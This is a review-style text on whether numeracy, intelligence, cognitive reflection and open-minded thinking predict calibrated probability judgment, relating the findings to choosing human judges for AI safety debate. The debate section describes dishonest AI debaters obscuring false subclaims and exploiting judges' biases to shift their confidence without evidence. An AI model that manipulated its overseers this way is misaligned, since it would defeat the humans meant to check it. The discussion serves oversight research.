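# Numeracy, thinking style and past accuracy as predictors of calibrated judgment

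## Calibration, the traits tested, and the judge in a debate

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a person states and how often that person is right. If someone marks a hundred claims as 70% likely and about seventy of them are true, that person is well calibrated at 70%. People differ a good deal in calibration, and psychologists have studied the differences since the 1970s, at first with general-knowledge quizzes and later also with forecasting tournaments, where volunteers put probabilities on future elections, wars and prices. Researchers have looked for good calibration among people who handle numbers well, do well on intelligence tests, say they welcome evidence against their own views, or have been right before. The best known of the last group are the "superforecasters", roughly the top 2% of the participants in one large tournament.

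The search also matters for AI safety. Since 2018, researchers in that field have worked on a method called debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a less capable judge, often a person, decides between them. Some versions ask the judge for a probability. If a short test could identify people whose probabilities can be trusted, good judges would be easier to find.

### Measuring calibration and accuracy

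In the usual laboratory task, a participant reads a statement, such as "France is larger than Costa Rica", decides whether it is true, and gives a confidence between 50% (a guess) and 100% (certain). Winman, Juslin and colleagues (2014), in *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*, gave 213 Swedish adults a hundred such statements. They also tested the approximate number system (ANS), an inborn sense of quantity. The simplest summary of a person's answers is the overconfidence score, which is mean confidence minus the proportion of correct answers. The score is positive if the person was too sure and negative if they were not sure enough.

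Tournaments mostly use the Brier score, which measures accuracy, or how close the probabilities came to what happened. The score is the sum of the squared differences between the probability the forecaster gave each possible outcome and the result, which is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for any other. Mellers, Stone and colleagues, in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), give the example of a forecaster who puts 75% on one of two outcomes and sees it happen. The score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. Had the other outcome occurred, it would have been 1.125. The scale runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst), and 50% on a two-way question always scores 0.5. Some researchers use half this sum, so their scale ends at 1, and Brier scores from different papers can be compared directly only if the papers use the same form.

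Suppose Ruth and Paul give the same answers to ten true-or-false questions. They each get seven right, but Paul is more confident in his answers.

| | Correct | Ruth's confidence | Paul's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions 1–5 | 3 of 5 | 60% | 80% |
| Questions 6–10 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 100% |
| All ten | 7 of 10 | 70% on average | 90% on average |
| Overconfidence score | | 0 | +0.20 |
| Mean Brier score | | 0.40 | 0.48 |

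Ruth's overconfidence score is 0.70 − 0.70 = 0, and she is right exactly as often as she says at both confidence levels. Paul's is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. For the Brier score, where lower is better, a correct answer at 60% scores 0.32 and a wrong one 0.72; at 80% the scores are 0.08 and 1.28; at 100% they are 0 and 2. Ruth's mean is (3 × 0.32 + 2 × 0.72 + 4 × 0.08 + 1 × 1.28) / 10 = 0.40, and Paul's is (3 × 0.08 + 2 × 1.28 + 4 × 0 + 1 × 2) / 10 = 0.48. Paul gets as many answers right as Ruth, but his Brier score is only slightly better than the 0.50 he would get by saying 50% to everything.

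The overconfidence score can mislead, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Someone who is too sure on hard questions and not sure enough on easy ones may score zero. Winman and colleagues therefore also computed a calibration score, which takes the gap between confidence and proportion correct at each confidence level, squares it, and averages the squares over all the answers. Ruth scores 0 on this and Paul 0.04. They reported resolution as well, which is how well a person's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A third person who was 70% confident in all ten answers and got seven right would be perfectly calibrated but have no resolution.

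Another person, Clara, says 100% every time and gets nine right. Her overconfidence score is +0.10, worse than Ruth's, but her Brier score is 0.20, half of Ruth's. Clara is less well calibrated than Ruth but more accurate because she knows more.

Most studies of individual differences in judgment measure accuracy, and only some measure calibration. A trait that correlates with good Brier scores may correlate with calibration, knowledge of world politics, or the patience to look things up. Winman and colleagues wrote in 2014 that they knew of no earlier study of how numeracy affects the match between people's probabilities and the facts.

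### What the tests ask

Numeracy is the ability to understand and use numbers, including probabilities and proportions. Older numeracy tests are too easy for educated people. *Measuring Risk Literacy* (Cokely, Galesic and colleagues, 2012) reports that 300 people in Berlin, mostly students and former students, averaged 9.7 on a standard eleven-item test, and nobody scored below 5. The paper introduces a replacement, the Berlin Numeracy Test, which has four harder questions. A computer version takes about three minutes and chooses two or three of the questions based on the person's earlier answers. One question describes a forest where a fifth of the mushrooms are red. Red mushrooms have a 20% chance of being poisonous and all others have a 5% chance, and the test-taker has to say how likely a poisonous mushroom is to be red. The answer is 50%, because out of every hundred mushrooms, 4 of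 the 20 red ones and 4 of the 80 others are poisonous. The Berlin participants got 41% of the four questions right on average, which leaves plenty of room for scores to distinguish more numerate people from less numerate ones.

Each puzzle in Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices shows a grid of abstract figures with one missing, and the test-taker picks the piece that completes the pattern. For example, if the figures gain a line from left to right and darken from top to bottom, the missing figure has to fit both patterns. The puzzles use no words or numbers. Psychologists use the score as a proxy for fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. The full test is too long for most studies. Winman and colleagues used 18 puzzles with a fifteen-minute limit, and Mellers and colleagues used a short form of 12.

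*Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) introduced the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), three short problems that each suggest a wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and people are asked what the ball costs. Ten cents comes to mind at once, but then the bat would cost only 90 cents more than the ball. The correct answer is five cents. Of Frederick's 3,428 respondents, most of them American undergraduates, a third got none of the three problems right and 17% got all of them. He also asked people how many others would solve the bat-and-ball problem. Those who had answered ten cents guessed 92%, and those who had answered correctly guessed 62%. People who gave the wrong answer mostly didn't realize the problem was tricky, which is presumably why researchers expect CRT scores to be related to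 overconfidence. But the CRT is partly a test of arithmetic. Its scores had a correlation of .56 with scores on the Berlin test among Cokely and colleagues' participants, so when a study uses only one of the two tests, it is hard to tell which ability explains the results.

Actively open-minded thinking, or AOT, is the disposition to look for evidence against one's own view and weigh it fairly. Researchers nearly always measure it by questionnaire. In the current eleven-item version, which appears on UBC Sauder's *Actively Open-Minded Thinking Beliefs (AOT)*, respondents rate their agreement with statements on a five-point scale. Their score rises if they agree that people should look for ways they could be wrong and falls if they agree that changing one's mind shows weakness. According to the same page, the questionnaire records what people believe about good thinking and is "not a measure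 of thinking itself".

In *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, Stanovich and Toplak (2023) review twenty-five years of work on their own version of the AOT scale. They report that scores predict performance on many reasoning problems, often even after controlling for cognitive ability. But the scores do not predict who avoids myside bias, the habit of favouring evidence for one's own side, even though avoiding it is very nearly what the scale is about. They also doubt that everyone interprets the items the same way. When asked whether beliefs should change with new evidence, a secular respondent may think of a preference between two soft drinks, while a religious one may think of faith in God.

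### Reading a correlation

Studies in this field report most results as correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relation between the two measures. Lower Brier scores are better, so a trait that helps correlates negatively with them. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that is associated with the other, so a correlation of .20 corresponds to 4%.

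A test that correlates .20 with accuracy accounts for 4% of the variance in accuracy. If both measures follow a bell curve, a person in the top half on that test has about a 56% chance of being in the top half for accuracy too. With a correlation of .50, the chance is 67%. When a test is used to select people, psychologists call its correlation with their later performance its validity.

Reliability is how consistently a test measures whatever it measures. The usual index, Cronbach's alpha, is high when people who do well on one item tend to do well on the others. Its maximum is 1, and researchers generally hope for at least .7. Short tests tend to fall below that; the four-item Berlin test had an alpha of .59. Researchers can also check reliability by giving people the same test twice. Cokely and colleagues did this five days apart and found an excellent correlation of .91, though only about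 a dozen people took part.

Low reliability hides real relations because part of every score is then luck, and luck on a test predicts nothing. The standard correction, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, puts a number on the loss:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the outcome)

The numeracy test in Mellers and colleagues' study of a forecasting tournament had an extremely low alpha of .11. It had three items, which 93%, 92% and 86% of the forecasters got right. The alpha of the forecasters' accuracy was .88. The square root of .11 × .88 is about .31, so a true correlation of .50 between numeracy and accuracy would have appeared as roughly .16. For the short Raven's test, which had an alpha of .71, the same true correlation would have appeared as about .40. A weak result for numeracy in that tournament is therefore poor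 evidence that numeracy does not matter.

An alpha of .11 from three questions that almost everybody passes is itself a rough estimate, and dividing by a number that small can turn noise into a large effect. Running the formula backwards therefore does not justify concluding that numeracy matters a great deal. The correction also doesn't help people recruiting judges, because they have to use the test scores as they are, including the part due to luck.

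Reliability also depends on who takes the test. Mellers and colleagues got an alpha of .65 from a seven-item AOT questionnaire. *The role of actively open-minded thinking*, a survey about genome-edited food, reports .70 among Americans and .62 among the Swiss, compared with .86 in earlier research. Correlations also shrink when the people in a sample are much alike. Frederick noted that most of his respondents attended selective colleges, so the differences he found between high and low scorers were probably smaller than they would be in the general population. The same caution applies to the tournament that Mellers and colleagues studied, which required a bachelor's degree for entry.

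### The judge in a debate

People can train an AI system by rating its answers only while they can tell good answers from bad ones. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a way to train systems beyond that limit. Two AI systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and a person judges which gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, so each system does better by exposing the other's mistakes. The scheme rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting.

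In their example, two systems debate where the judge should go on holiday. The first proposes Alaska and the second Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali because it is warmer. The first system objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line of argument down to a statement that the judge can settle, without covering everything there is to say about the two places.

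Later versions build this narrowing into the rules. A debater breaks the argument into subclaims, the two sides pick one they dispute and break it up in turn, and so on. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that has written a large change to a program while a second system looks for faults. The second says that one function returns a wrong value, the first traces the function step by step, and the dispute narrows to which version of a software library is running on the live system. A person can check that quickly without reading the rest of the code. A known weakness of the method is that a dishonest debater can break an easy question into subclaims so hard that the honest debater cannot find the false one, even when both know it is there. The paper's remedy is for one AI system to put a probability on every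 subclaim and for the other to win by showing that some probability is wrong. The method still depends on human judgment, which the proofs treat as an oracle, a source of answers that the procedure simply consults. How accurate that judgment has to be is a separate question.

Human judges can also give probabilities directly, as they did in the experiments of *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). This let a judge who was confused after a debate stay near 50% instead of picking a side. The paper argues that debate remains useful even when it cannot settle every question, provided that judges are not confidently wrong in ways a debater could exploit.

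It matters whether the claims a judge rates 80% likely are true 80% of the time. Suppose a conclusion depends on three independent subclaims all being true, and the judge gives each one 80%. The conclusion then appears to have a 51% chance of being true. If the claims this judge rates 80% likely are true only 65% of the time, the real figure is 27%. Training makes this problem worse when the debater's reward follows the judge's probability, because the debater gains from anything that moves the judge from 65% to 80% without new evidence, and a long training run amounts to a thorough search for such things. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) is motivated by the same concern, that people rely on biases that advanced AI systems may learn to exploit.

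A consistent error would be less serious because the organisers could correct it. If claims a judge rated 80% likely were always true 65% of the time, the organisers could find this out from old questions with known answers and read the judge's 80% as 65%. It is harder to correct a judge whose 80% means 80% on a geography quiz but 55% after a fluent argument from a machine, because that judge would pass a calibration test made of quiz questions. Resolution matters too, since a judge who says 50% to every claim may be perfectly calibrated but gives the debaters nothing to learn from.

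Knowledge of the subject probably matters less for a judge than for a forecaster, because the debaters supply it. This makes Brier scores from forecasting tournaments less useful for choosing judges. A forecaster can get a good score by following the news closely, but that won't help a judge decide which version of a software library is running.

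## Laboratory studies of numeracy, intelligence and confidence

### Numeracy and number sense in a geography quiz

The most direct evidence that numerate people are better calibrated comes from the Swedish experiment by Winman and colleagues. Most experiments of this kind use students, but this one invited 2,000 people aged 20 to 60 who lived in or near Uppsala, excluding the districts where students live. The national statistics agency supplied the names. Of those invited, 332 answered the letter and 213 took part, for a gift certificate worth 1,000 kronor. The participants resembled the Swedish population in education and income, though 62% were women. People willing to attend two laboratory sessions may still differ from the roughly 90% who did not take part.

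Winman and colleagues also used an unusual quiz, drawing its hundred statements at random from a database of countries. A hunch should therefore have been right about as often in the quiz as in the world. Quiz writers like surprising facts, and someone whose hunches are usually right will look overconfident on trick questions. Hardly anyone takes sides on country sizes, though, and numeracy may help less on subjects where people do.

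The researchers scored numeracy by averaging each person's results on three measures: the Berlin test, an easier standard test, and a questionnaire on which people rate their own ability with numbers. To measure number sense, they flashed blue and yellow dots on a screen for a fifth of a second, too briefly to count, and asked which colour had more dots.

They had a specific reason to expect numeracy to matter. People find it easier to tell apart proportions near 0 or 1 than proportions in the middle, so the step from 99% to 100% feels bigger than the step from 50% to 51%. Winman and colleagues describe this distortion with a formula that is easiest to read in odds, where the odds of a probability p are p / (1 − p):

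perceived odds = (stated odds)^k

When k is 1, there is no distortion. When k is below 1, numbers in the middle of the scale feel closer together than they are, so a person looking for the number that matches their confidence picks one that is too high. With k = 0.5, a person whose hunch deserves 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, says 90%, because odds of 9 to 1 feel like 3 to 1. A hunch that deserves 60% comes out as 69%. The person may have an accurate sense of what they know and become overconfident only when they turn it into a number.

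The results fit this account fairly well. On average, participants got 67% of the statements right and were 70% confident, an overconfidence score of only +0.03. Nearly all the overconfidence was in the less numerate half of the sample, and the average score in the more numerate half did not differ clearly from zero. When Winman and colleagues plotted the proportion correct against stated confidence, the line for less numerate people was flatter and more curved, as the formula predicts.

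Number sense, the suspected cause of the distortion, was almost uncorrelated with overconfidence (−.02). Learned skill with numbers therefore seems to matter more, although the formula is not the only possible reason. Some people may not understand what saying 70% means, even though the instructions explained it.

### Confidence in an answer, a score and a rank

After the quiz, the participants estimated how many of the hundred statements they had judged correctly, and where they ranked among people like the others in the study. Moore and Healy, in *Trouble With Overconfidence*, call guessing too high a score overestimation and guessing too high a rank overplacement. They found that roughly 64% of empirical studies of overconfidence looked at overestimation and 5% at overplacement. The Uppsala participants' errors went in different directions, although people often treat these errors as one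 failing. The participants were slightly too sure of individual answers, yet they guessed they had got 51 right when the average was 67. They also placed themselves at the 43rd or 44th percentile.

Participants underestimated their scores partly because some of them misunderstood chance. Guessing at true-or-false statements gets about half of them right, but some participants estimated their scores at far below half.

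The table gives the correlations between the three abilities and each kind of error. Lower calibration scores, higher resolution scores and lower scores on the number-sense measure indicate better performance.

| | Overconfidence score | Calibration score | Resolution | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeracy | −.33 | −.33 | .18 | .08 | −.15 |
| Raven's matrices | −.23 | −.22 | .08 | .09 | −.07 |
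| Number sense (imprecision) | −.02 | .01 | .02 | −.05 | −.02 |

A correlation of −.33 means that someone in the more numerate half has about a 61% chance of being in the less overconfident half. Numeracy did not help people estimate their total score, and its weak relation with overplacement disappeared once Winman and colleagues controlled for age, gender, intelligence and quiz score. With the same controls, people with a sharper number sense ranked themselves slightly more realistically. The researchers had not predicted this, and they call their explanation post hoc.

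A judge in a debate gives probabilities for particular claims, so the first three columns matter most. Of the measures in those columns, numeracy is most weakly related to resolution, which a judge needs as well as calibration.

The participants also rated the probability of pairs of statements joined by "and", such as "France has more inhabitants than Peru and Sweden has more inhabitants than Estonia". A pair can never be more probable than either of its halves, but half the time the participants gave the pair a higher probability than at least one half. More numerate people made this error a little less often (a correlation of −.21), though even the most numerate quarter made it often. A judge who is well calibrated on single subclaims might therefore still combine them badly. Whoever runs the debate can work around this fairly easily by combining the judge's probabilities for the subclaims.

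### Climate graphs, Sudoku and trick problems

Winman and colleagues' result needs support from other tasks, and so far it has little. Fischer, Schütte and colleagues (2018), in *How Well Do COP22 Attendees Understand Graphs on Climate Change Health Impacts*, tested 58 people at the United Nations climate conference in Marrakesh and 82 students from a mathematics lecture in Heidelberg. Both groups answered questions about three graphs from a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They found the graphs hard. The conference attendees got 33% of the questions right and the students 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. On one graph, which had a reversed logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the attendees misidentified the more cost-effective of two measures.

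Among the attendees, numeracy correlated .36 with accuracy. Among the students the correlation was −.15, not statistically distinguishable from zero. This difference is more likely due to the test than to numeracy mattering for only one group. The test had only two items, even fewer than the numeracy test in the forecasting tournament described earlier, and the students averaged 84% on it, so most of them had the same score or nearly so.

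The study provides limited evidence about numeracy and calibration. Fischer and colleagues do not report whether the more numerate people within either group were better calibrated. But the mathematics students, the more numerate group, were less overconfident than the conference attendees (+0.04 against +0.14). Confidence was also related to accuracy among the students (.29) but not among the attendees (.10). However, the two groups differ in many ways besides numeracy. Each person also rated their confidence on only three questions, which is far too few to tell whether an individual is well calibrated.

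Sidi, Morsanyi and Ackerman (2026), in *Math Anxiety and Metacognition*, studied feelings about numbers in two online experiments, with 209 and 200 adults. The experiments used six problems in the style of the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) and eighteen Sudoku puzzles, three of which had no solution. Each puzzle showed a mostly filled grid, and participants had to find the digit that belonged in a marked cell. They rated their confidence after every answer and later filled in questionnaires on math anxiety, general anxiety and subjective numeracy. Subjective numeracy is a person's own view of their ability with numbers, measured by questions such as how good they are at working with fractions.

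In both experiments, people solved about 55% of the CRT problems but were about 77% confident. Those with more math anxiety were more overconfident, with standardised coefficients of .19 and .25 after Sidi and colleagues controlled for gender and the other questionnaires. (A standardised coefficient reads much like a correlation, with the other measures held constant.) They were less confident and solved fewer problems than less anxious people, but the difference in confidence was smaller than the difference in success. Subjective numeracy did not predict overconfidence in either experiment, because people who rated themselves good with numbers were more confident and also more successful, by roughly the same amount.

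The effect of math anxiety on overconfidence is small. The full set of predictors accounted for 4.3% of the variance in overconfidence in the first experiment and 3.0% in the second, where the model as a whole narrowly missed significance. The effect may have something to do with seeing numbers, because anxious people were also more overconfident on Sudoku puzzles, which require no arithmetic. When Sidi and colleagues replaced the digits with letters in the second experiment, math anxiety no longer predicted overconfidence. However, different people solved the two versions, and the letter puzzles turned out to be harder, so the switch to letters may not be the only reason the results differed.

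None of this contradicts the Swedish study, because Sidi and colleagues did not test how good people actually were with numbers. Winman and colleagues combined a self-rating scale with two tests, and Sidi and colleagues' results suggest that the tests accounted for most of the combined measure's predictive power. Anyone screening for numerate judges should probably give them problems to solve instead of asking them to rate their own ability.

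### Confidence minus accuracy

All three studies used some form of the overconfidence score, which has a flaw that affects every correlation with ability. Suppose Nora and Tom each answer a hundred geography questions and say they are 80% confident in every answer. Nora gets 80 right and Tom gets 60. Nora's score is 0.80 − 0.80 = 0 and Tom's is 0.80 − 0.60 = +0.20.

Tom is overconfident on this quiz, and anyone who relies on his 80% will go wrong. But Nora hasn't shown better judgment about what she knows. Like Tom, she gave every answer the same number, but she knows more geography. If the next quiz covers a subject that Tom knows and Nora doesn't, their scores could swap.

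The overconfidence score is confidence minus accuracy, so it can correlate negatively with accuracy even when people have no insight into their own accuracy. If confidence is unrelated to accuracy in a group, and the two vary equally from person to person, the correlation between accuracy and the score is −1/√2, or about −.71. Fischer and colleagues found correlations of −.66 and −.53. Sidi and colleagues found stronger correlations on the CRT problems, −.80 and −.79, because success varied much more than confidence did (standard deviations of roughly 30 and 18 percentage points). Differences in overconfidence on those problems therefore largely reflected differences in failure rate.

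Anything that helps people answer correctly will therefore appear to reduce overconfidence. Numeracy, intelligence and cognitive reflection all help people answer correctly, so their correlations with overconfidence are suspect unless the analysis accounts for this effect.

In Winman and colleagues' quiz, accuracy and overconfidence had a correlation of −.41, which they describe as partly an artefact. They therefore tested whether numeracy still mattered when they held constant the number of correct answers, Raven's score, age and gender. It still mattered, but less, with a coefficient of −.21 for overconfidence and −.26 for the calibration score.

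With accuracy held constant, any difference in overconfidence is a difference in confidence. The −.21 therefore means that among people who did equally well on the quiz, the more numerate were less confident, by about two percentage points for each standard deviation of numeracy. This is evidence that more numerate people have better judgment and don't just know more geography, but the difference would be hard to notice in any one person.

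### Intelligence and cognitive reflection

Intelligence seems to predict calibration less well than numeracy does. In the Swedish data, Raven's scores correlated −.23 with overconfidence, in line with earlier work by Stanovich and West that Winman and colleagues cite. But Raven's scores also correlated .46 with numeracy, so each measure's correlation with overconfidence may partly reflect the other. Partial correlations with overconfidence, calculated from the published figures, are about −.26 for numeracy when Raven's scores are held constant and about −.09 for Raven's scores when numeracy is held constant.

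Among equally numerate people, those who are better at matrix puzzles are only slightly less likely to be overconfident. Raven's scores were also almost unrelated to resolution (.08). These results come from one study that used a shortened, timed Raven's test, and a longer test might be a better predictor.

The case for cognitive reflection depends heavily on which tasks are compared. In Sidi and colleagues' study, success on six CRT problems correlated −.80 with overconfidence, but this doesn't prove that reflective people know their limits, because overconfidence was measured on the same six problems. A fairer comparison uses CRT success to predict overconfidence on the Sudoku puzzles, where the correlations were −.17 with digits and −.22 with letters.

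Even these results are not free of the artefact, because people who solved more CRT problems also solved more puzzles. They were also justifiably more confident on the puzzles (.28 and .36), but their success outpaced their confidence. A lack of hubris doesn't really explain this, although the CRT's design suggests it.

Winman and colleagues did not give their participants the CRT, so their quiz results don't show whether CRT scores predict calibration in general knowledge. The evidence on overestimation is mixed. In *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, Li, Hale and Moore (2025) cite a 2011 study by Hoppe and Kusterer in which cognitive reflection did not predict overestimation.

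### The Dunning-Kruger dispute

The same subtraction underlies a long argument about the Dunning-Kruger effect, the claim from a 1999 paper by Justin Kruger and David Dunning that the least skilled people overrate themselves the most. *Primus inter pares effect in high schools* recounts that in their test of logical reasoning, the bottom quarter of participants stood at the 12th percentile on average but put their reasoning ability at the 68th and their test score at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning called this a double burden because poor reasoning both leads people to wrong answers and keeps them from seeing that the answers are wrong.

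Critics reply that the usual graph would show a similar pattern even if unskilled people were no worse than others at judging their own performance. Suppose everyone who takes a test puts themselves at the 60th percentile, regardless of how they did. The bottom quarter average about 12.5, the middle of the range from 0 to 25, so they overestimate by 47.5 points. The top quarter average 87.5 and underestimate by 27.5. Yet the best and the worst in this group are equally unable to judge how they did.

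Luck exaggerates how much low scorers appear to overestimate themselves. Some people score in the bottom quarter because they had a bad day, and it may be sensible for them to rate themselves above their score. *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* describes the concerns about comparing quarters in this way and reports no strong evidence of the effect in creative tasks. One remedy is to sort people by their scores on half of the test and measure their overestimation on the other half, so that the same bad luck doesn't affect both.

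Kruger and Dunning accept that the lowest scorers are mathematically bound to overestimate themselves, but their concern is how large the error is. They also found in an experiment that people became better at recognising the limits of their own ability after a short training in logic, which is harder to explain by arithmetic. The double burden explanation predicts this result, because the training gives people the skill they need to spot their mistakes.

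Another reply comes from asking people how confident they are in their estimates of their own scores. If poor performers knew they were only guessing, those who guessed worst should have little confidence in their guesses. *Unskilled and unaware* reports that, among low performers, this confidence instead rose with miscalibration. This supports Kruger and Dunning's account, though the same paper calls it debatable whether miscalibration in general shows a lack of awareness.

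Both sides are probably partly right. Everyone's self-ratings sit too close to some middling value, which produces most of the pattern in the famous graph, but lack of skill also makes people somewhat worse at judging their own performance. Sidi and colleagues see a similar pattern in their own results, where anxious people knew that they were worse at the problems but not how much worse. The critics' point creates the bigger problem for choosing judges, because an organiser who picks the people with the smallest gap between estimate and score on one test will mostly pick people who are good at that test.

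### Whether overconfidence is a trait

Screening also assumes that a person who is overconfident today on one task will be overconfident next month on another. Earlier studies that Li and colleagues review found correlations in overconfidence between tasks of anywhere from .07 to about .5. In the largest of Li and colleagues' own tests, 381 baseball fans predicted the winners of ten games, attempted ten of Raven's matrices and guessed the weights of ten people from photographs. After each task, they estimated their own score, the average score, and how everyone's scores would be distributed.

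Overestimation on one task correlated only weakly with overestimation on another, at .12 on average, and the average for overplacement was .10. When 138 of the fans were tested again ten months later, the averages were .15 and .19. Correlations between the first and second scores on each measure of overconfidence ranged from .17 to .46, compared with .71 for a questionnaire about open-minded thinking. Li and colleagues conclude that the evidence that overconfidence is a trait is mixed.

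They did find that overprecision, or being too sure that one knows the truth, was consistent from task to task, at .68. But they measured it by subtracting the spread of each person's guesses about everyone's scores from the true spread. The true spread is the same for all participants, so their ranks depend only on how narrowly they spread their guesses. The .68 therefore shows that some people habitually draw narrower distributions than others, which is consistency in confidence. It doesn't show that anyone is consistently wrong. In their poster summarizing the project, Li, Hale and Moore (2024) say that overprecision might be stable, "depending on the elicitation method".

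The claim that confidence is a stable trait is much less controversial. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* cites many studies in which people who were more confident than others on one mental task were also more confident on the rest. In these studies, confidence was related to ability but distinct from it. Problems arise when researchers subtract accuracy from confidence, partly because accuracy on a short task is so noisy.

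The baseball predictions are an extreme case. Scores on the ten games had a standard deviation of 1.55, close to the 1.58 expected from ten coin tosses. There is no sign that some people were better than others at picking winners, and luck made up about half of the variance in overestimation on that task, so a low correlation with other tasks was almost guaranteed. Li and colleagues answer that accuracy has to be subtracted from confidence because that is how overconfidence is defined. They are right, but measuring overconfidence this way would take many more than ten questions.

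The Adult Decision-Making Competence battery, a set of tests that Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff published in 2007, has the same problems. Its confidence subscale uses the same answer format as the Swedish quiz. The score is 1 minus the absolute difference between mean confidence and proportion correct. Nora would get 1.00 and Tom 0.80, so her knowledge of geography would improve her score on the subscale, just as it does on the ordinary score.

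In *Individual differences in overconfidence*, Binnendyk and Pennycook (2024) tried to measure overconfidence separately from ability. In their Generalized Overconfidence Task, people see blurred images for a quarter of a second each and choose what each one showed, for example a chimpanzee or a baseball player. The images are so hard to make out that skill should hardly matter, so differences in people's estimates of their scores should come from their general confidence. They report that some people consistently overestimate themselves, and that these people are also more inclined to believe conspiracy theories.

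Li and colleagues gave the task to their returning baseball fans, who got 5.6 of the ten images right on average but thought they had got 2.4, fewer than the 5 expected from blind guessing. The Uppsala participants made the same mistake about their quiz. This makes a low estimate on the task hard to interpret. It may reflect humility, or the person may not have worked out how many answers guessing would get right, which is a matter of numeracy.

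Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026) offer the strongest defence of the trait in *Individual differences in overconfidence* (a different paper, despite the title). They gave the same people many measures of overconfidence across tasks, forms and dates. They agree that any two measures correlate only modestly, but argue that the measures share a common core, which is stable over short and long periods and remains when the tasks require largely different abilities. This last check is important because shared ability could account for much of the agreement in Sidi and colleagues' experiments. Overconfidence on the CRT problems correlated .30 and .39 with overconfidence on the puzzles, but success on the two tasks also correlated (.34 and .41). Lawson and colleagues also report that traits linked to the core generally work through either confidence or accuracy, not both.

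Modest correlations and a stable core are compatible, and a standard formula shows how. If the average correlation between single tasks is r, the reliability of a score averaged over n tasks is

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With Li and colleagues' average correlation of .12 between tasks for overestimation, a score from three tasks has a reliability of .29, and reaching .70 takes about seventeen tasks. Seventeen tasks would therefore measure someone's general overconfidence quite well, but the score would correlate only about .29 with that person's overconfidence on one new task. Even a perfect measure of general overconfidence would correlate only .35 with it, the square root of .12. Some of this limit comes from luck, because the new task has only ten questions. The prediction would be more accurate if the person judged hundreds of claims of the same kind.

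## Laboratory studies of actively open-minded thinking

Actively open-minded thinking (AOT) describes how people tend to treat evidence, whereas numeracy and intelligence tests measure ability. An able person may have no habit of looking for reasons to change their mind. In theory, AOT is the trait closest to what a debate judge does, but the experiments mostly support the narrower claim that people who score high on AOT questionnaires look at more evidence before they answer.

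### From Baron's theory to a questionnaire

The psychologist Jonathan Baron named actively open-minded thinking (AOT) and developed the idea in works from 1985 onwards. He describes thinking as searching for possible answers and evidence, then drawing inferences from what the search finds. In his account, people go wrong by searching too little and by favouring the answer they already have. A mechanic who suspects a dead battery should also test the alternator, and shouldn't explain away a good reading from the battery. Baron also holds that people should be only as confident as their search justifies, which is a reason to expect people who think this way to be well calibrated.

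Keith Stanovich and Richard West wrote the first widely used questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking in the 1990s, for studies of college students. *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration* (Haran, Ritov and Mellers, 2013) used a seven-item version for the general public, with items that Baron thought were closest to his theory.

Several other concepts overlap with AOT. Need for cognition is the enjoyment of hard thinking, but a person can satisfy it by inventing reasons for what they already believe. Need for closure, a term from the psychologist Arie Kruglanski, is the wish for a definite answer and a dislike of open questions. It makes people stop searching early, but someone with little need for closure may still weigh evidence unfairly. Philip Tetlock, who studied political experts' forecasts over many years, divided the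 experts into hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many, and found that the foxes were better calibrated. His distinction is about how experts build explanations, but the questionnaire he used to sort them borrowed items from the need-for-closure scale, so in practice it is hard to separate from need for closure.

Haran and colleagues found that actively open-minded thinking (AOT) correlated with two related measures, need for cognition (.36) and the Cognitive Reflection Test (.30).

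### Searching for evidence before answering

In the first of their three studies, Haran and colleagues paid 183 Americans 50 cents each to look at pictures of scattered objects, such as 47 balls in four colours. Each picture stayed on the screen for four seconds. Participants could look again as often as they liked, with the objects in new positions each time, and the number of looks was the measure of information search. They then said which kind of object was most common and how confident they were. They also gave a range that they were 80% sure contained the total number of objects.

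Participants were well calibrated as a group on the first question, with 72% of answers correct and an average confidence of 69%. They were badly overconfident on the second, where only 52% of their ranges contained the right number, when 80% should have. The same people were looking at the same pictures, so their calibration depended on the form of the question.

Haran and colleagues' regressions imply that AOT correlated at about .25 with the number of looks (on a logarithmic scale), .18 with correct choices and .28 with the number of ranges that contained the true total. People who scored one point higher on the seven-point AOT scale gave successful ranges about 11 percentage points more often, on average. Need for cognition, grit (perseverance towards long-term goals) and the tendency to hold out for the best option did not predict performance.

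This is evidence about calibration, but it doesn't show that open-minded people have a better sense of how much they don't know. People who looked more often gave ranges about as narrow as other people's (the correlation between looking and width was −.07), and their ranges contained the right number more often. They were also more confident in their choices, and their confidence matched their accuracy somewhat better.

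Haran and colleagues then tested whether search explained the link between AOT and performance. If AOT helps because it makes people look more, it should predict little about performance once the analysis holds the number of looks constant. Search explained the whole link for choosing the most common object and part of it for the ranges.

An analysis like this cannot rule out that careful people both look more and try harder. In the second study, Haran and colleagues therefore randomly assigned 220 new participants to two, five or eight looks instead of letting them choose the number.

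| Looks | Correct choices | Confidence in choices | Ranges containing the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61% | 56% | 41% |
| 5 | 72% | 64% | 41% |
| 8 | 71% | 70% | 37% |

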